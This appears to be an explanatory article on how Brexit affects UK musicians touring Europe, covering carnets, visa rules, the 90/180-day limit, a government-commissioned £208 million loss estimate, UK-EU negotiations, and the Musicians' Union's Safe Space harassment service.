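Nash has won a Brit Award, has toured for 20 years and gets millions of streams. She lost about £26,000 on her last European tour and £13,000 on her last UK one. She takes three musicians, a sound engineer, a lighting engineer, a tour manager, a guitar technician and sometimes a photographer on tour. Backing tracks would be cheaper than a band, but she thinks they would spoil the show. She let one crew member go six days before the European tour, and she started selling pictures of herself on the subscription site OnlyFans to make money and draw attention to the problem.

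One artist's accounts can't show what musicians in general earn, but Nash's losses suggest that Brexit is only part of the problem. She also lost money in the UK, where she needed no customs forms. She said the price of rehearsal rooms had doubled and that rehearsing for Glastonbury used up her fee.

Pohl gave the MPs figures from a 2024 survey of union members. Among those who had worked in the EU before Brexit, 75% said their income had fallen and 59% said touring there was no longer viable. Voluntary surveys like this may exaggerate, as the MP Damian Hinds had said earlier in the hearing about a similar survey by Equity, the actors' union.

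A UK Music survey covered a wider group, including songwriters and producers as well as performers. According to Channel X94, 32% said Brexit had affected them in 2024, and 95% of those had earned less that year. That is about 30% of all respondents, well below Pohl's 75%, but many of those surveyed may never have had European work to lose.

In June 2026, the campaign group European Movement UK published bleaker findings: more than a quarter of British musicians had lost all their EU work, and average tour earnings had fallen by 45% (Davis, 2026, *One in four UK musicians has lost all EU work since 2021*). The group wants closer ties with the EU, so its numbers need the same caution as the union's.

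### Taking a band to Europe

Before Brexit, a British band could load a van with instruments and T-shirts and drive from one EU country to the next.

The band first has to find out whether its members need visas or work permits. The rules differ in each of the four countries, and Germany's work permit arrangements also vary by region. Some countries waive the requirement, but they differ on who counts as a performer and how long the waiver lasts. No single official guide covers all four countries. The UK's business department publishes country guides, but not all of them give the visa requirements. Pohl said the government does not see it as its job to provide one central source.

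The union tries to fill the gap with guidance that includes a flowchart of the paperwork. Pohl admitted that giving this guidance is risky, since bad advice could ruin a member's tour.

A band also needs a carnet, a customs document, to take a vanload of equipment, though a guitarist can take a guitar and an amp without one. The band lists every item, pays a fee and puts down a security deposit, which Pohl said is usually 30% to 40% of the equipment's value. On £20,000 of equipment, that is £6,000 to £8,000. She told Jarvis that carnets cost at least £300 or £400 and can cost thousands, but it is unclear whether her higher figure includes the deposit. The band should get the deposit back if it brings everything home, but it has to pay it before playing any shows.

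Merchandise is sometimes the only profitable part of a tour, but selling T-shirts or CDs requires a customs registration number, and the duty can depend on where the goods came from. If a factory in China made a T-shirt and a British firm printed it, customs treats it as Chinese. A T-shirt made in the EU can move around the EU freely. Nash therefore buys her merchandise from European companies, business that used to go to British suppliers.

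French customs held one MU member for two hours and fined him €600 over a missing document. He had the registration number and had completed an online customs declaration, which was all the union thought he needed. The union believes customs made a mistake and planned to try to recover the money.

The 90/180-day rule affects musicians and crew who work for several artists more than those who do one short tour. Suppose the band's drummer spends 60 days in the Schengen area, from 1 March to 29 April, and another singer then offers her a 45-day European tour starting on 1 July. All 60 days still count towards the limit, so she reaches it on 30 July and misses the last 15 days of the tour. A holiday in Spain in June would leave her even fewer days for the tour.

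Employers respond by changing whom they hire. Robbie Williams had to send his whole crew home after 90 days and bring out a second one, which Pohl called "complete madness". A musician who had worked with the singer Anastacia for 12 years lost the job because of the rule, according to the MP Anneliese Midgley. Anastacia's European tours often included Britain, so he lost British work too.

Freelances who travel alone have a similar problem. An orchestral player might once have spent a fortnight in Europe with an opera company, then taken a job in another country. One musician told Pohl that a European orchestra he used to work for now refuses to hire people with UK passports.

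Trucks are the biggest difficulty for orchestras. Pohl told the MPs that a truck carrying equipment from the UK can make only three stops in the EU before it has to return. Many orchestras own trucks with controlled temperature and humidity, built to carry instruments worth £4 million to £10 million. These now sit unused while the orchestras hire European hauliers. Madalska-Gayer put the cost at up to £16,000 a day, but also at around £30,000 a tour. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the daily figure is an extreme case. Even £30,000 is a large share of the surplus of up to £100,000 that a tour normally made before Brexit.

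### The £208 million estimate

DCMS's *The economic benefits of touring and impact of EU exit* (2026), published on 27 August, provides the most thorough evidence on the cost of reduced touring in the EU. The research firms Ipsos and Nordicity, commissioned by the culture department, estimated that it cost the UK £208 million in gross value added and 2,490 full-time equivalent jobs between 2022 and 2024. Gross value added is roughly the value of what businesses produce minus what they spend on supplies, so the figure does not measure musicians' lost wages.

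The researchers used interviews with people in the industry and data from PRS, which collects royalties for songwriters, according to CMU's *Brexit has had significant effect on European touring for UK musicians* (2026). VIP-Booking's *UK touring in EU remains 21% below pre-Brexit levels* breaks the results down:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| All UK music performances in the EU, 2024 against 2019 | down 21% |
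| Performances in small and mid-sized venues | down 22% |
| Performances in arenas and stadiums | up 56% |
| Direct loss to UK live music, 2022 to 2024 | £81.6 million |
| Loss to UK live music including knock-on effects | £180.2 million |
| Loss to EU countries | about £1.04 billion |

The remaining £27.8 million of the UK loss was in orchestras, theatre, dance and visual arts.

The total number of shows fell by 21% even though the number of big shows rose by more than half, so big shows must be a very small share of the total. The decline was in the venues where new acts build an audience. This fits Pohl's argument that stars can pay a team to handle the paperwork, while a new band has to do it alone.

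The £208 million is less certain than the fall in the number of shows. More than half of the live music figure is knock-on effects, such as a haulier losing work and then spending less elsewhere. The researchers also had to judge what would have happened without Brexit, after a pandemic and a sharp rise in costs. Madalska-Gayer told the MPs not to look at Brexit in isolation from inflation and other pressures. Her members' earned income from touring has fallen by 8% since January 2021, a much smaller drop than in music performances overall.

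Some evidence does point to Brexit, however. Tom Peters of Equity told the same hearing that official statistics showed a 19% fall in performing arts exports to Europe between 2016 and 2023. The EU was also the only market where these exports had not recovered from the pandemic. If Covid were the main cause, exports to other markets should have stayed low too.

Some of those who supplied evidence also had an interest in a high figure. Contributors included the Association of British Orchestras and the Cultural Exchange Coalition, an alliance of UK and EU arts organisations that campaigns for easier touring. Dave Webster, the MU's head of international, is one of the coalition's spokespeople, according to Music Week's *Report finds Brexit red tape cost UK touring sector £208m*.

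Pohl cares most about the EU's loss. She told Jarvis that the EU had seen touring as a British problem in earlier negotiations, and that the research showed an economic cost to both sides. The EU figure is about five times the UK one, presumably because audiences spend money where the concert is. The size of the loss gives EU governments a reason to negotiate, but the UK government paid for the research and has an obvious use for the figure in talks.

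### What Pohl wants and what the governments have agreed

Pohl's main demand is a single visa waiver for the whole EU, so that musicians would not need separate permits for each country. She also wants a way around the 90-day limit. Both need the EU's agreement. At the hearing she gave the MPs a list of smaller changes, most of which the UK could start on by itself:

- negotiate lower carnet fees with the London Chamber of Commerce, one of the providers
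- let musicians at St Pancras or Ashford get the stamp they need for instruments containing protected materials such as ivory
- process A1 forms faster, which show where a worker pays social security
- set up an export office with staff who can answer musicians' questions by phone
- rejoin a trade convention that would simplify the rules on where merchandise was made

Peters said that some opera singers had gone unpaid until they produced an A1 form, and that the wait for the form was seven months. The tax office would need only more resources to process the forms faster, so there seems to be no reason to wait for a deal with the EU.

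The visa waiver is harder to get because the UK may have little to trade for it. Peters thought the UK already let most EU artists in for up to three months on fairly generous terms. If he is right, the EU has less reason to make concessions. Matt Hood of Spotlight, a casting service, countered that performers he had met in Spain and Germany felt shut out of Britain. Pohl added that independent festivals were booking fewer EU artists.

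Labour's 2024 manifesto named touring artists among those who would benefit from fewer trade barriers, and an earlier policy document pledged to push for a visa waiver, according to the Musicians' Union's *Touring in the EU*. At a summit in London on 19 May 2025, the UK and the EU recognised the value of touring artists, which Pearle* (2025), the European live performance federation, welcomed. Nine months later, Pohl told the MPs that she believed the will was there but that there had been "no concrete changes yet".

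Digital carnets launched across the UK, the EU, Norway and Switzerland on 1 June 2026. Westminster Brief reported that a minister had presented this to the Commons as progress. Digital forms should save some time, but they do not remove the deposit. Pohl had also heard that a musician who replaced a broken item on tour would have to apply and pay again.

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its recommendations on 15 June in *Cultural touring in the EU* (2026), and the government responded on 4 September. In October the minister, Ian Murray, said that the UK and the EU were "exploring solutions" (Simpson, 2026, *Fans are losing the chance to experience music from across Europe*). More than 300 cultural groups then urged leaders to break the deadlock at their next summit (Cooke, 2026, *Political leaders should use UK-EU Summit to “break the deadlock over touring*).

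That summit took place in Brussels on 20 November 2026 and produced deals on food exports, carbon trading and youth mobility. On touring, the two sides committed only to talks. The leaders declared in the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) that the existing trade agreement "functions effectively", apart from "certain barriers" that need further work. A major renegotiation therefore seems unlikely.

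Gumble's *Swift Action Needed to Tear Down EU Touring Brexit Barriers* (2026) reports that UK Music's chief executive, Tom Kiehl, called the commitment important but urged both sides to begin formal talks on specific solutions. The Musicians' Union responded similarly in *MU Responds to UK-EU Summit Joint Statement 2026* (2026), welcoming the recognition of touring artists and asking for real action.

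The youth deal may help a few musicians. According to *FAQ* (Edwicker, 2026), it will allow 100,000 people under 31 from the UK to live, work and study in the EU for up to three years, in no more than three countries. The UK government expects the scheme to start by January 2030. A young violinist might use it to spend a season in Germany, but it would not help a band touring six countries in a fortnight.

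### Sexual harassment and Safe Space

Pohl's work on safety began before she led the union. The MU set up its Safe Space service in the early days of the #MeToo movement. She told Music Week in 2020 that its first purpose was to gauge how common sexual harassment was in the industry. By then she had personally handled hundreds of reports, and had tried to offer each person support, validation and advice. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, credits her with leading the MU's wider campaign against harassment.

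Hundreds of reports to Safe Space show that harassment is widespread enough that musicians need the service, but not what share of musicians experience it, because some victims will not know about Safe Space and others will not want to use it.

Freelance musicians have particular reasons not to report harassment. A singer on a two-week tour may have nobody to complain to except the person who hired her, who may also decide whether she gets the next job, while an orchestra with permanent staff can have a personnel department and a complaints procedure. Nash told the MPs that music has no watchdogs or HR departments, and that the people meant to help artists are usually the ones hurting them. She was talking mainly about money, but a musician with a harassment complaint also has nowhere independent to go.

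A union can talk with that musician in confidence and advise them on what to do next. It has much less power over a promoter or bandleader it does not employ, and a case becomes awkward if the accused is also a member. Pohl said in 2020 that she had raised awareness and was still fighting to improve workplace culture. It is unclear how many of the reports led to action against anyone.
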